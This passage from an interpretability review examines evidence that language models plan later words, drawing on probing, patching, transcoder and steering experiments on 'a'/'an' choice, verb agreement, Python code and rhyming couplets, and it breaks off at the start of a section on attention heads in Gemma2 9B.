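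In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked for more. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When they repeated the request with 64 of Llama's own numbers in the prompt, its first number averaged 9.4. This matches the theory, but at a mean of −30 Llama's first number moved further from the true mean, and Qwen showed no significant difference at any of the seven means they tried. The experiment also measured the models' output, so it is only indirect evidence about what their hidden states contain.

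### Whether the model or the probe makes the inference

A flexible probe may infer a property of the later text on its own, and Pochinkov and colleagues warn that this may make a model seem to have plans it doesn't have. A high probe score is little evidence of planning until we know how well someone could predict the same property from the prompt alone.

Features of the prompt can sometimes predict whether a model will answer correctly almost as well as its hidden states can. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe on hidden states with predictors that used prompt features, including the question's category. Difficulty varied widely by category, with the models getting 62%, 33% and 20% of the questions right in different categories. The hidden state added 2.4 percentage points to the best of these predictors, which was within the noise. On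 questions about obscure subjects, it did 2.5 points worse. The paper distinguishes correctness from the choice between refusing and making something up. The model makes that choice itself, so something in its hidden states must produce it, but the model need not represent whether its answer is correct.

However, for the larger models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, predictions from hidden states were better than those made without them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a result in between for models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. Adding hidden states to a predictor that already used features of the question raised its AUROC by about 0.05.

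In other experiments, the task itself determines the property being predicted. Some mathematics problems take six steps whoever solves them, so a probe can predict six steps by identifying the type of problem. ParaScopes has a similar weakness because its prompts specified a title and the topics to cover. Every paragraph of a text about volcanoes, for example, is likely to be about volcanoes. Hidden states that recorded only the subject of the whole text, and nothing specific to the next paragraph, could therefore account for much of the 76%. Another paragraph from the same text would be a better baseline than an empty context. The experiment with two unrelated topics avoids this problem, but it used only 20 pairs.

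### Readable information that the model does not use

Dong and colleagues' probes could predict from hidden states which animal a model would write about. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the choice of animal depended on those states. They paired story openings that led a model to write about different animals, then replaced the hidden states at the last token of one opening with those from the other, in every layer at once. This guaranteed that the next token would be the one that followed the other opening, and every later position that attended to the patched token received the replacement values. If the choice of animal was stored there, the model should have switched animals.

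The other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every patched model, and the original animal stayed the same in more than 70%. Llama-3 8B, which had given the best probe results, responded only slightly more than the others. Some switches to the expected animal would also happen by chance once the patch had disturbed the story.

This is strong evidence that the readable information at the last token did not decide the animal, but weaker evidence that the model had made no decision. The rest of the prompt was unchanged, so later positions could still attend to "Mia and Dad were busy polishing their car" and arrive at the same fox. The information might also have been stored redundantly at several positions. A fuller test would replace the relevant hidden states at all of them, but that is close to replacing the whole prompt, so a change of animal would not show that the model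 had already chosen one.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports a similar failure for problem difficulty. A probe could estimate how hard a problem was from a reasoning model's hidden states. Steering changed the probe's estimate, but at the strength tested it did not change how long the model reasoned, which is the behaviour one would most expect it to affect.

### Looking for the route not taken

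Failed probes are as hard to interpret as successful ones. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) examined whether a model that chooses between two routes also represents the one it rejects. The prompts described small maps in words, with two possible first moves, A and B, that led through several places to different rewards. Gemma-4-31B answered with a single letter. A probe had to pick out the second place on the rejected route from six candidates, using the hidden state just before that letter.

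The first choice of target, the last place on the rejected route, was dropped before the main experiment because it was the place with the lowest reward in the prompt in all 300 pilot maps. For the new target, Sion scored maps in pairs that differed in the rejected route, and counted a pair as correct only if the probe was right about both maps. The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs, compared with 1/36, or 0.028, expected from random guessing. A baseline that used seven simple features of the text and the model's chosen letter, but no hidden states, scored 0.195.

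The probe's failure on the rejected route doesn't show that Gemma does not represent it, because the same probe also failed to identify the first place on the chosen route, which was given explicitly in the prompt. The places had random labels, and comparing the hidden state with a fixed vector for each label did not work. When Sion instead represented each label by the hidden state at the point where the model had read it, accuracy on pairs rose to about 0.69.

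That success was as inconclusive as the failure. Only two places were possible at this depth, one on each route, so a decoder that could identify the place on the chosen route could find the other by elimination. A decoder that did this scored 0.818.

For the final version, Sion added a fork to the rejected route, with a reward down one branch and a dead end down the other. The two maps in a pair differed only in which branch led to the reward. The labels came before the rules that differed, so the causal mask made the labels' hidden states identical in both maps. The probe could tell the branches apart only from the hidden state just before the answer. Chance was now 0.5, and the probe scored 0.521, with a 95% interval from 0.480 to 0.557.

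This time the failure is somewhat informative, because the probe passed two tests of its sensitivity. It identified the first place on the chosen route, out of twelve candidates, with an accuracy of 0.886, and how the route continued with an accuracy of 0.756. An earlier attempt scored only 0.399 on the first test, which would have suggested that the model did not represent where its chosen route led. The improvement came from using a different layer and several times as much training data.

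The information may still have been present despite the score of 0.521. The probe examined one position in one model and could only find information of a particular form. Earlier positions might hold the rejected route, and attention could retrieve it from there. When the differing rules came before the labels, so that the labels' hidden states could also carry information about the route, the probe scored 0.703. The test might also have missed a small effect. Sion estimated that if the true advantage over chance were 0.02, a new test with 600 groups of maps would detect it only about 35% of the time, and decided not to run one.

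The position just before the answer is also an unpromising place to look for the rejected route. The model only has to output one letter there, and nothing it writes afterwards depends on that route. Training would therefore be unlikely to make the model copy the route into the final hidden state, even if it had computed the route earlier to compare the rewards. Experiments on graph tasks have found information about unused paths, but in those tasks the model has to write out a path.

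### What a claim based on probing needs

The first requirement is a good predictor that uses only the text. It should have access to all the information in the prompt and be flexible enough to use it. In one of Sion's comparisons, a baseline with as many parameters as the probe scored 0.403, while one built differently scored 0.571. A probe that scored 0.5 would have beaten the first baseline but not the second.

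A control task measures how much the probe can learn on its own. Researchers train the same probe on arbitrary or shuffled labels, as Shai and colleagues did with their shuffled beliefs. If it does as well on these as on the real labels, its score is not evidence about the model. Sion's first probe had this problem, since versions trained on shuffled targets also scored 0.020. When a probe fails, researchers also need to check that it can find something the model certainly represents.

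Matched prompts that differ only in the later text can rule out explanations that a baseline misses, but they are difficult to construct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so the difficulty was identical. Before the result appeared in either answer, a probe picked out the correct one with a score of 0.740, where 0.5 is chance. But in a second set of such pairs, the result came later in the correct answer 78% of the time, so the probe may have detected how much text remained before the result.

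Matching also changes the accuracy expected by chance. A probe with no information can get both maps in a pair right half the time if it always gives opposite answers for the two. Sion at first assumed a rate of one quarter, and in a simulation of such a probe, the original test gave a false positive every time.

Finally, changing the information should change the later text. Pal and colleagues and Pochinkov and colleagues intervened on the model by copying hidden states into unrelated or empty contexts, which tests what the model can do with a hidden state when it has little other information. Testing what it normally does requires intervening while the original prompt is still there, as Hanna and Ameisen did. They add that the animal stories would be a poor test of planning even if the patch had worked. The fox in one of their examples is "small" and "curious", but those words fit many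 animals, so the model could write them before settling on one.

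## Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" depends more strictly on the next word than the choice of an adjective like "small" or "curious" does. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the article is "an" if the next word is "accountant" and "a" if it is "bookkeeper". A model could choose the noun first and then the matching article, or it could write the more common article and then choose a noun that fits. Both methods produce correct English.

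Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to test their definition of planning. It requires a single representation of a later word both to cause that word at least two places further on (forward planning) and to shape the words leading up to that word so that they fit it (backward planning). "An accountant" is about the smallest case that can meet both conditions, because only one word, "an", comes before the planned noun.

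### From "accountant" to "an"

To find such representations, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which imitate the feedforward network in each layer. If h is the vector that enters this network, the transcoder computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

For the Qwen-3 models, z has 163,840 entries, called features, in each layer, and the transcoder's training pushes most of them to zero on any given input. An active feature adds its column of W_dec to the hidden state, and comparing that column with the model's output weights shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. The researchers labelled features using these tokens and the texts that activated the features most.

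They then traced how the features affect one another on a single input. They replaced the feedforward networks with the transcoders, added a correction for the transcoders' errors on that input, and held the attention weights and the scaling between layers fixed. Each feature's activity is then a weighted sum of what came before it, so they could calculate exactly how much one feature directly raises any later feature or output token. A feature circuit is a map of the most important of these effects.

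One circuit comes from Qwen-3 14B on the prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is". The prompt includes the sentence about the biologist because, without an example, the models often didn't continue with an article. At the final "is", features for accounting activate features that promote the token "accountant" or its beginning, "acc". These in turn activate features that promote an indefinite article, which raise the probability of "an".

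The accounting features appear to represent the word wherever it comes up, so they don't seem to be specific to planning. Whether they amount to a plan depends on how they affect the choice of "a" or "an".

### Why small models write "a"

The full dataset has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 need "an". A model that always wrote "a", as the two smallest models did, would be right 77% of the time. All the models wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, so the differences between them are in those that needed "an".

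| Qwen-3 model | Share of "an" cases it got right | Features for the noun, in the "an" cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | None | Very few |
| 4B and 8B | In between, rising with size | Many when the model was right, far fewer when it was wrong |
| 14B | Over 80% | Many, and only slightly fewer when it was wrong |

These scores somewhat understate the models' ability, because a model is marked wrong even when it represents "bookkeeper" and correctly writes "a" before that noun. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the right article, the larger models wrote the expected noun more than 80% of the time, and even the small ones did so fairly often, so an inability to identify the noun doesn't fully explain the small models' failures. Small models typically seem to identify the noun one step too late to use it in choosing the article.

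To test whether the noun features affect the article, the researchers automatically selected features that were active at the final "is" and either promoted the expected noun or had that noun in five of their ten most activating texts. In sentences that a model had got right, they set these features to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. In sentences that it had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. This also worked on the 4B and 8B models. Those models evidently do connect the noun to the article, and they fail at least partly because the noun features are not active enough.

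This design is biased. One test disturbs only successes, which can mainly get worse, and the other disturbs only failures, which can mainly get better, so almost any disturbance could look effective. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated both interventions on the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm, but multiplying them did not help, so the improvement from multiplying the noun features is the more convincing result. It would be stronger still if multiplying the features of a wrong noun, such as "therapist", did not make "an" more likely.

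Neither intervention had much effect in sentences that needed "a". This makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and uses the upcoming noun only to switch to "an". A model that predicted articles only from their frequency in this dataset would have a loss of 0.26 on each "a" and 1.47 on each "an", so working out the noun early reduces the loss more than five times as much when the article is "an". A correct "a" is therefore little evidence of planning, and three quarters of the sentences in the dataset need "a".

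### Other ways to get the article right

Perhaps the noun features directly raise the probability of "an". The vector that an "accountant" feature adds to the hidden state might happen to resemble the output weights for "an". If some other mechanism raised "a" and "an" together wherever an article was due, this resemblance would be enough to make "an" the likelier of the two, and the model would not have to work back from the noun to the article.

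Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features again while freezing all the other features at their original values, which left only the direct effect. Zeroing the noun features then did less harm, and multiplying them lowered the probability of the right article as often as it raised it. So most of the influence must pass through other features, presumably including the ones that promote an article. The test doesn't show what those features compute. They might respond to the sound of the noun, or the model might have learned noun by noun which ones take "an".

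Another experiment counts against the direct explanation. When the researchers used the noun features to steer models that were continuing children's stories, the models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. This result is also a problem for a strong claim about planning. Activating a representation of a noun evidently affects the article when the sentence already calls for one, but doesn't make the model prepare for that noun in general.

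Another objection is that the model may store "an accountant" as one unit, as it might store "New York", so that "an" is only the beginning of the unit. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a task where such storage is much less plausible. The models had to repeat and complete texts such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where the right verb depends on the result of the subtraction. When the answer was 1, the two smallest models failed to write "is", the 4B model scored just below chance, and the 8B and 14B models were always right. Features for the number 1 activated features that promote "is", and changing them changed the verb.

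The small models could do the arithmetic, since they wrote the correct number even when the researchers supplied the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog". This is better evidence than the noun task that a model can be able to produce a later word and still not use it to choose an earlier one, because in the noun task the article narrows down the possible nouns and makes the right one easier to predict.

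However, the number task shows only that stored units can't explain every case. The model might still store "an accountant" as a unit. It could also choose the verb using a representation of "singular" that it computes without first settling on the number 1. Features for numbers above three were rare, either because the models have none or because the transcoders missed them.

### Spanish and Chinese

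A Spanish version of the task worked badly. The prompt "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The marine animal with eight tentacles is") calls for "el pulpo", and other descriptions call for a feminine noun with "la". No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the planning features had little effect. The researchers found few such features, and these often represented the noun in English. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very capable in Spanish. An English noun feature would also be of limited use, because "octopus" has no grammatical gender and the model would need another step to choose the article.

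Chinese, which the Qwen models handle well, puts a measure word between a number and a noun, a little like "head" in "four head of cattle". The researchers wrote ten sentences that each led to a different measure word, then replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The measure word changed as intended in about 20% of cases in the smaller models and 52% in the best case. With the other features frozen, the effect was about half as large. The direct explanation therefore accounts for more here than it did for English articles, possibly because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

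### What the training rewards

The loss on "an" alone can reward a model for identifying the noun early, and instruction tuning isn't necessary for a model to learn to write "an" correctly. Hanna and Ameisen ran the base versions of the Qwen-3 models on the same sentences, and from 1.7 billion parameters upwards they wrote "an" correctly slightly more often than the tuned versions did. On the number task, only the tuned models became reliable at writing "is". The researchers attribute the difference to the training data, since descriptions of professions resemble ordinary documents and instruction tuning concentrates more on mathematics. They traced circuits only in the tuned models, so the idea that the base models choose the article in the same way is a reasonable assumption.

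A model with 1.7 billion parameters doesn't learn to plan for the noun, even though doing so would lower its next-token loss. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn planning only after they have used up simpler ways of lowering the loss, because each kind of agreement needs its own mechanism. Always writing "a" is one of those simpler ways.

### Steering towards a noun

All of this comes from a single family of models and depends on transcoders, which few other models have. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that strongly suggest one of the two. For each pair they averaged the hidden states over the training questions for each noun and took the difference,

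$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{whale}} - \bar h_{\text{elephant}}\big).$$

They added s to the hidden state at a single token near the end of a new question about elephants, before the model began its answer. For each model, they used the layer and position where steering worked best. The position was usually the last word of the question.

Steering made the models answer "whale" more often, and it also made them use "a" more often and "an" less often. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, including those with only one billion parameters. The noun was harder to change. When a question strongly suggested one animal, steering towards the other made the models name that other animal much less often than a question about it would have. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", especially in instruction-tuned models.

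Maar and colleagues regard the shift in articles as evidence of backward planning, but steering could also change the article directly, regardless of its effect on the noun. Every pair contrasts a noun that takes "an" with one that takes "a", so the direction s may contain information about the article as well as the noun. The researchers could separate the two by computing s from questions whose answers contain no article, such as "elephants" and "whales", and checking whether it still shifts "an" to "a". The result for the smallest models therefore needs particular care, since Qwen-3 models of similar size never wrote "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's task. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that small models could answer easily, and put two examples before each question, one with "a bicycle" and the other with "an airplane".

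Maar and colleagues addressed a similar problem in a smaller experiment with Gemma 3 27B. The questions had the form "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the model had to continue from "Now there". The answer was always 1 or 3. They distinguish planning, in which a representation of the number determines the verb, from what they call improvisation, in which the model works out the verb without representing the number. When they steered the model towards the answer 1 on the question about the keys, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1". The steering must therefore have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

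The question about the keys was an unusually good case, though. Across all questions with the answer 3, steering produced "is" 9.4% of the time and "1" 9.0% of the time. In the other direction, it changed "is" to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number to 3. This second pattern looks more like a signal about the verb than a plan for the number. The same model may have both mechanisms.

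The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model doesn't seem to have one general mechanism for planning. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that matter most for rhyme contribute little to choosing between "a" and "an".

### Planning and improvising in code

In these tasks the researchers knew in advance which later word to look for. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) tried to find planning without specifying the word or how far ahead it would come. They studied Gemma-2-2B on short Python problems and used sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's output into features much as transcoders do.

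Their method looks at the moment when the model predicts some token and asks whether an active feature is a plan for a later one. The feature must meet two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding:** the later token is among the few that the feature promotes most.
- **Precursor influence:** if one subtracts the feature's direction from an earlier hidden state and lets the model write on, the next token changes, at least one token in between changes, and the later token disappears from the output.

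Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature encodes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears. They leave a case unclassified if the token already appears in the prompt or if steering makes the output nonsensical.

In one problem, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It writes "sorted(marks" and then a comma, followed by an instruction to sort by the element with index 1. At the comma, a feature that promotes "1" is already active. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead and never wrote the instruction. The comma is like "an" here, because it is needed only if something else follows.

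Nainani and colleagues applied the method to 60 problems that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma had solved. It classified 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Using the same criteria, they found only improvisation when the model completed the carrot couplet. The base version solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the planning problems may simply be harder, and the tuned model has a perfect score on both groups only because the problems were selected from those it had solved. They report that the base model often planned on these problems too, but they don't count how often.

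The criterion of precursor influence is weaker than it looks. If steering changes the next token, the rest of the program may well change too, so a particular digit can disappear even if it was never the goal. Testing how much the criterion proves would require steering with equally strong features that don't encode the digit and measuring how often it disappears anyway.

In one of Nainani and colleagues' examples, the model has to write a function that computes tetrahedral numbers, using the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. They trace the plan for the "2" in this formula back to a feature at the word "find" in the instruction. But "find" comes before "tetrahedral number" in the prompt, and a hidden state cannot depend on words that come after it. At "find", the model had no information about which function it would write, so the feature can't have been a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature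 still made the model abandon the formula for an incorrect recursive program, which shows that an intervention can easily meet the criterion without removing a plan.

On the same problem, the base model wrote a wrong formula containing a minus sign, although it had active features promoting both "-" and "2". When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. This result is harder to dismiss than the first, because merely disrupting the model would be unlikely to correct its answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the base model had two competing plans, and that instruction tuning mainly helps a model choose between plans it can already form.

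## Rhyming couplets

Couplets are a harder test of backward planning than choosing "an" before "accountant", because a rhyme can shape a whole line of verse and not just one earlier word. The best-known evidence comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the carrot couplet. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and choose the rhyme only at the end of the line.

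### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles the transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used on Qwen-3, except that each feature can add to the output of later layers as well as its own. They traced backwards from the word "rabbit" to the features that had raised its probability, which led them to the line break. Features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for words that share that sound, including "rabbit" and "habit". These strengthen features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit".

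The "rabbit" features also help to produce the word "like", three words before the rhyme, by activating features that typically come before comparisons. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features and had Haiku rewrite the line, it produced lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. The features must carry something specific to "rabbit", because "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme and a representation of the required sound therefore can't explain the change.

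To find out where these features matter, the researchers went through the tokens one at a time, suppressing both candidates and injecting a feature for "green" from a different poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it leads sensibly to its last word. In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

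The 70% measures how well an artificial plan works, not how often Haiku makes a plan itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or Haiku does not always plan. They also say that their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. They present these cases as proof that a mechanism exists in particular contexts. They do not report how strongly they steered, as Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?*, and this makes the experiment harder to repeat on another model.

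### Weighing several endings

Haiku's features for two possible endings at once are what we might expect from next-token training. Let r be the last word of the line. The probability of the next word w is then

$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{text})\,P(w \mid r, \text{text}).$$

Suppose that just before "like", a predictor gives the line a probability of 0.6 of ending in "rabbit" and 0.4 of ending in "habit". Suppose also that the next word is "like" with probability 0.3 if the line will end in "rabbit" and 0.05 if it will end in "habit". The predictor should then give "like" a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. If "like" does come next, Bayes' rule raises the probability of "rabbit" to 0.18/0.20, or 0.9.

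The loss on the words in the middle of a line can therefore train a model to estimate how the line will end, but not to settle on one ending at the line break. A model that gave all the probability to "rabbit" would predict the middle words badly whenever the poet planned to end on "habit".

Suppressing one candidate ending shifts weight to the other, which would change both the last word and the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues observed both changes. Their interventions are good evidence that representations of possible endings shape the line, but they don't show that Haiku had already chosen "rabbit" when it began to write. Lindsey and colleagues describe the model as considering several alternatives.

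The candidates probably help little in predicting "His", the first word of the line. If so, the model may have learned to compute the candidates at the line break because doing so reduced the loss on later words. This would be pre-caching, but no one has tested this explanation.

### Changing the word to rhyme with

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's hidden states, so they have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Maar and colleagues applied the steering method they had used on questions about elephants and whales. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each group. They used 85 lines from each group to calculate the steering directions and the other 20 for testing. They steered at either the last word of the first line or the line break, whichever worked better for the model being steered.

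After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", for example, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards the "light" group, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In most of the 23 models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering worked much less often only in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already poor at rhyming.

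Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but this is weak evidence of planning because it would also work on a model that doesn't plan. A model that didn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line would then have to retrieve the sound from the first line through attention. Changing the hidden state at "wing" to resemble the state at "light" would make the model retrieve the sound of "light" and rhyme with that, much as editing the prompt would.

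Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "dark" and "night", and copied hidden states from one run into the other. For this pair, they copied at the first layer, where the hidden state is still little more than the word itself. The model then ended the next line with "light".

The causal mask is another reason to look beyond the last word. It prevents the hidden state at "wing" from depending on the line break that follows, and at that point the line could still continue with "and song". The line break is the first position where the model can determine that "wing" is the word to rhyme with, so it is the natural place to prepare candidates for the end of the next line.

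### Changing the line break

Ma and Rui first tested whether the coming rhyme could be read from the hidden state at the line break. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write new ones. They then trained linear probes to predict the last word of the new line, which came an average of eight tokens after the line break. These probes did far better than their probes on ordinary text, which at that distance had done no better than guessing frequent tokens.

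The probes at the line break also did better than probes on the first tokens of the second line, which suggests that the line break specifically holds this information. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the line break and the first token after it grew from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to eight billion parameters had no clear gap, but the largest models did.

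However, a probe that predicts "light" may only have detected the sound of "night", from which it can guess a common rhyme. Ma and Rui also warn that attention might have carried the information to the line break without the model using it afterwards. They tested this by patching, with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair. The table shows how often the model's line took the other prompt's rhyme when they replaced the hidden state at one position in every layer.

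| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The first column is unsurprising because changing the last word affects every later position, including the line break. The second column is more informative because the original word is still in the first line, where the model can attend to it. In Gemma-3-27B, the last word and the line break then indicate different rhymes, and the model usually uses the one at the line break. In each of the other 13 models Ma and Rui tested, changing the line break redirected at most 7% of lines. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B therefore carry information about the rhyme at the line break but hardly use it.

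Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time showed that the effect shifts from the last word to the line break around layer 30. The last word had a strong effect in early layers, which then fell sharply, while the effect of the line break rose to an average of 63% at layer 33. The rate for individual pairs of prompts ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeated the experiment with steering, on more prompts and ten rhymes, and found the same pattern. Steering at the line break produced the new rhyme in about 85% to 95% of lines between layers 30 and 40.

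The researchers traced this route to five attention heads. At the line break, three heads gave at least 95% of their attention to the last word of the first line, but patching those three had almost no effect. Patching the five heads that attended to it most redirected 46% of lines. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only what these five heads received from the last word. This redirected 57% of lines, about 90% as many as replacing the whole hidden state did (63%). Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect. Patching the feedforward networks at the line break had no effect either, so attention seems to transfer the information.

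These heads may carry only the sound of the word. If so, the model would use the line break to store the sound it has to rhyme with, without yet having any candidates for the next line's ending. Lindsey and colleagues mention that models often store information at punctuation. An effect at the line break is harder to explain as the model reading from the original context than an effect at the last word, but it doesn't show that the model has selected a word.

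Maar and colleagues also found strong effects at the line break in Gemma3 27B, and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. One feature in Gemma2 9B makes it somewhat less likely that the line break is a simple relay, merely copying the sound that came before it. The feature is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after a first line with that rhyme, but not at the break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. We would expect a relay to activate it at both breaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature doesn't distinguish line breaks after lines with this rhyme from those after lines with another rhyme, which fits that model's lack of response to steering at the line break.

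However, Gemma3 27B can rhyme without attending to the line break. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the line break, to the last word, or to both. The model still rhymed well if either one was available, but poorly when both were blocked. The words leading up to the rhyme prepared for it best when neither was blocked. The model seems to store the same information in both places and rely on the line break when they conflict.

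### The smallest models

Jacopin's results for small models agree with this. In Gemma 2 2B, he replaced the whole hidden state at a line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that was identical except for the word to rhyme with. Only 11 of 1,260 lines rhymed with the other poem's word, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two hidden states did differ, so the line break carried some information about the word, but that information had no measurable effect on the rhyme.

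When Jacopin injected a feature that promotes "around" into Gemma 2 2B at the line break, the model began its next line with that word in 703 of 720 cases. The intervention affected only the next word, and the rhyme stayed the same, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." Such results can mislead experiments on planning, because an intervention can visibly change a line without changing any plan for its ending.

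An earlier paper on two of the same models, Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), made a related mistake. It reported that steering changed the rhyme at only one position, which looked like a replication of the result for Haiku. That position was the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, where an added feature can promote a word directly, without any plan. Changing the line break had no effect on the rhyme, as Jacopin's correction of July 2026 acknowledges. In later tests, random features also had most of their effect at the last token, though that effect was much smaller.

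None of this contradicts the findings about Haiku, where the effective position was several words before the rhyme. Jacopin also selected features that directly promote certain words as output, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from a completed line. This difference doesn't affect the patching experiment, which used no features. The simplest explanation is that these small models find the rhyme when they need it. Nainani and colleagues' finding that Gemma-2-2B improvised the end of the carrot couplet supports this explanation.

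### Do the words in between fit?

A representation of the rhyme counts as backward planning only if it also makes the earlier words suit the rhyme. To test this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the same model to supply the missing word. For example, they checked whether the model, given only "And stood for years, enduring every", would write "trick" or another word that rhymes with "brick".

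In every model, the words in between pointed to the right group of rhymes more often than to other groups, which should not happen if the model wrote its lines without regard to the rhyme. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

This test detects preparation for a rhyme, but it may also detect a shared subject. A first line that ends in "wing" is likely to be about birds, so the second may be too, and "sing" becomes a natural ending even without planning. Steering helps because the first line keeps its original subject while the rhyme changes. But the steering direction may also bring in a subject. Many words that rhyme with "light" have to do with light and darkness, and an average over lines that end in such words probably carries some of that meaning, so the model could produce "Bathed in a golden" from the meaning alone.

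The test also can't show how early the preparation began. In "Echoing whispers of legends, though the day and the night", the words "the day and the" are enough to make "night" likely, so a model that starts preparing three words before the end can do well on this test.

Hanna and Ameisen used a different test on Qwen-3 models. The 32-billion-parameter model wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, and each model completed them. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels also counted. Hanna and Ameisen then found features for the sounds at the end of the first line, reversed and strengthened those features, and added features for a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. This made the 14B model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

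Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, and in the larger models these changes came earlier than those from ordinary random sampling. To test whether the new words suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line. They kept the first line of the couplet and had the model complete each version while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the words written under steering had not made that rhyme more likely.

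Once steering stopped, the models finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, which is about the normal rate for the 14B model. They finished the original lines with that rhyme nearly 100% of the time, but this figure is inflated because the researchers had selected lines that rhymed. The larger models did show a slight tendency in the direction that backward planning would predict.

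Hanna and Ameisen's tracing suggests that the effect was so small because the larger Qwen models improvise most of the second line. The rhyme features play little part at the start of that line. Near its end, features that detect the approaching line ending cause attention to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. When the researchers strengthened these features too early, the models rhymed more than two words early, and sometimes several times over, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, every model above 0.6B rhymed less than 20% of the time on couplets where it had previously succeeded.

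In a few couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that prepared for a particular word a short distance ahead. For example, a feature for "night" could be active before the model wrote "in the night". When they steered models with such features during the continuation of children's stories, the 14B model sometimes produced phrases that fit the word, such as "She saw a cat in the night". But at most 10% of its outputs contained the word, made sense and had changed to fit it.

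### Two heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues also looked for the components that let a rhyme affect earlier words. They steered the instruction-tuned Gemma2 9B at the line break and examined points in the middle of the second line where this changed the continuation. After "Soaring above", for instance, steering changed whether the model continued with "where true joy will sing" or "bathed in golden light".

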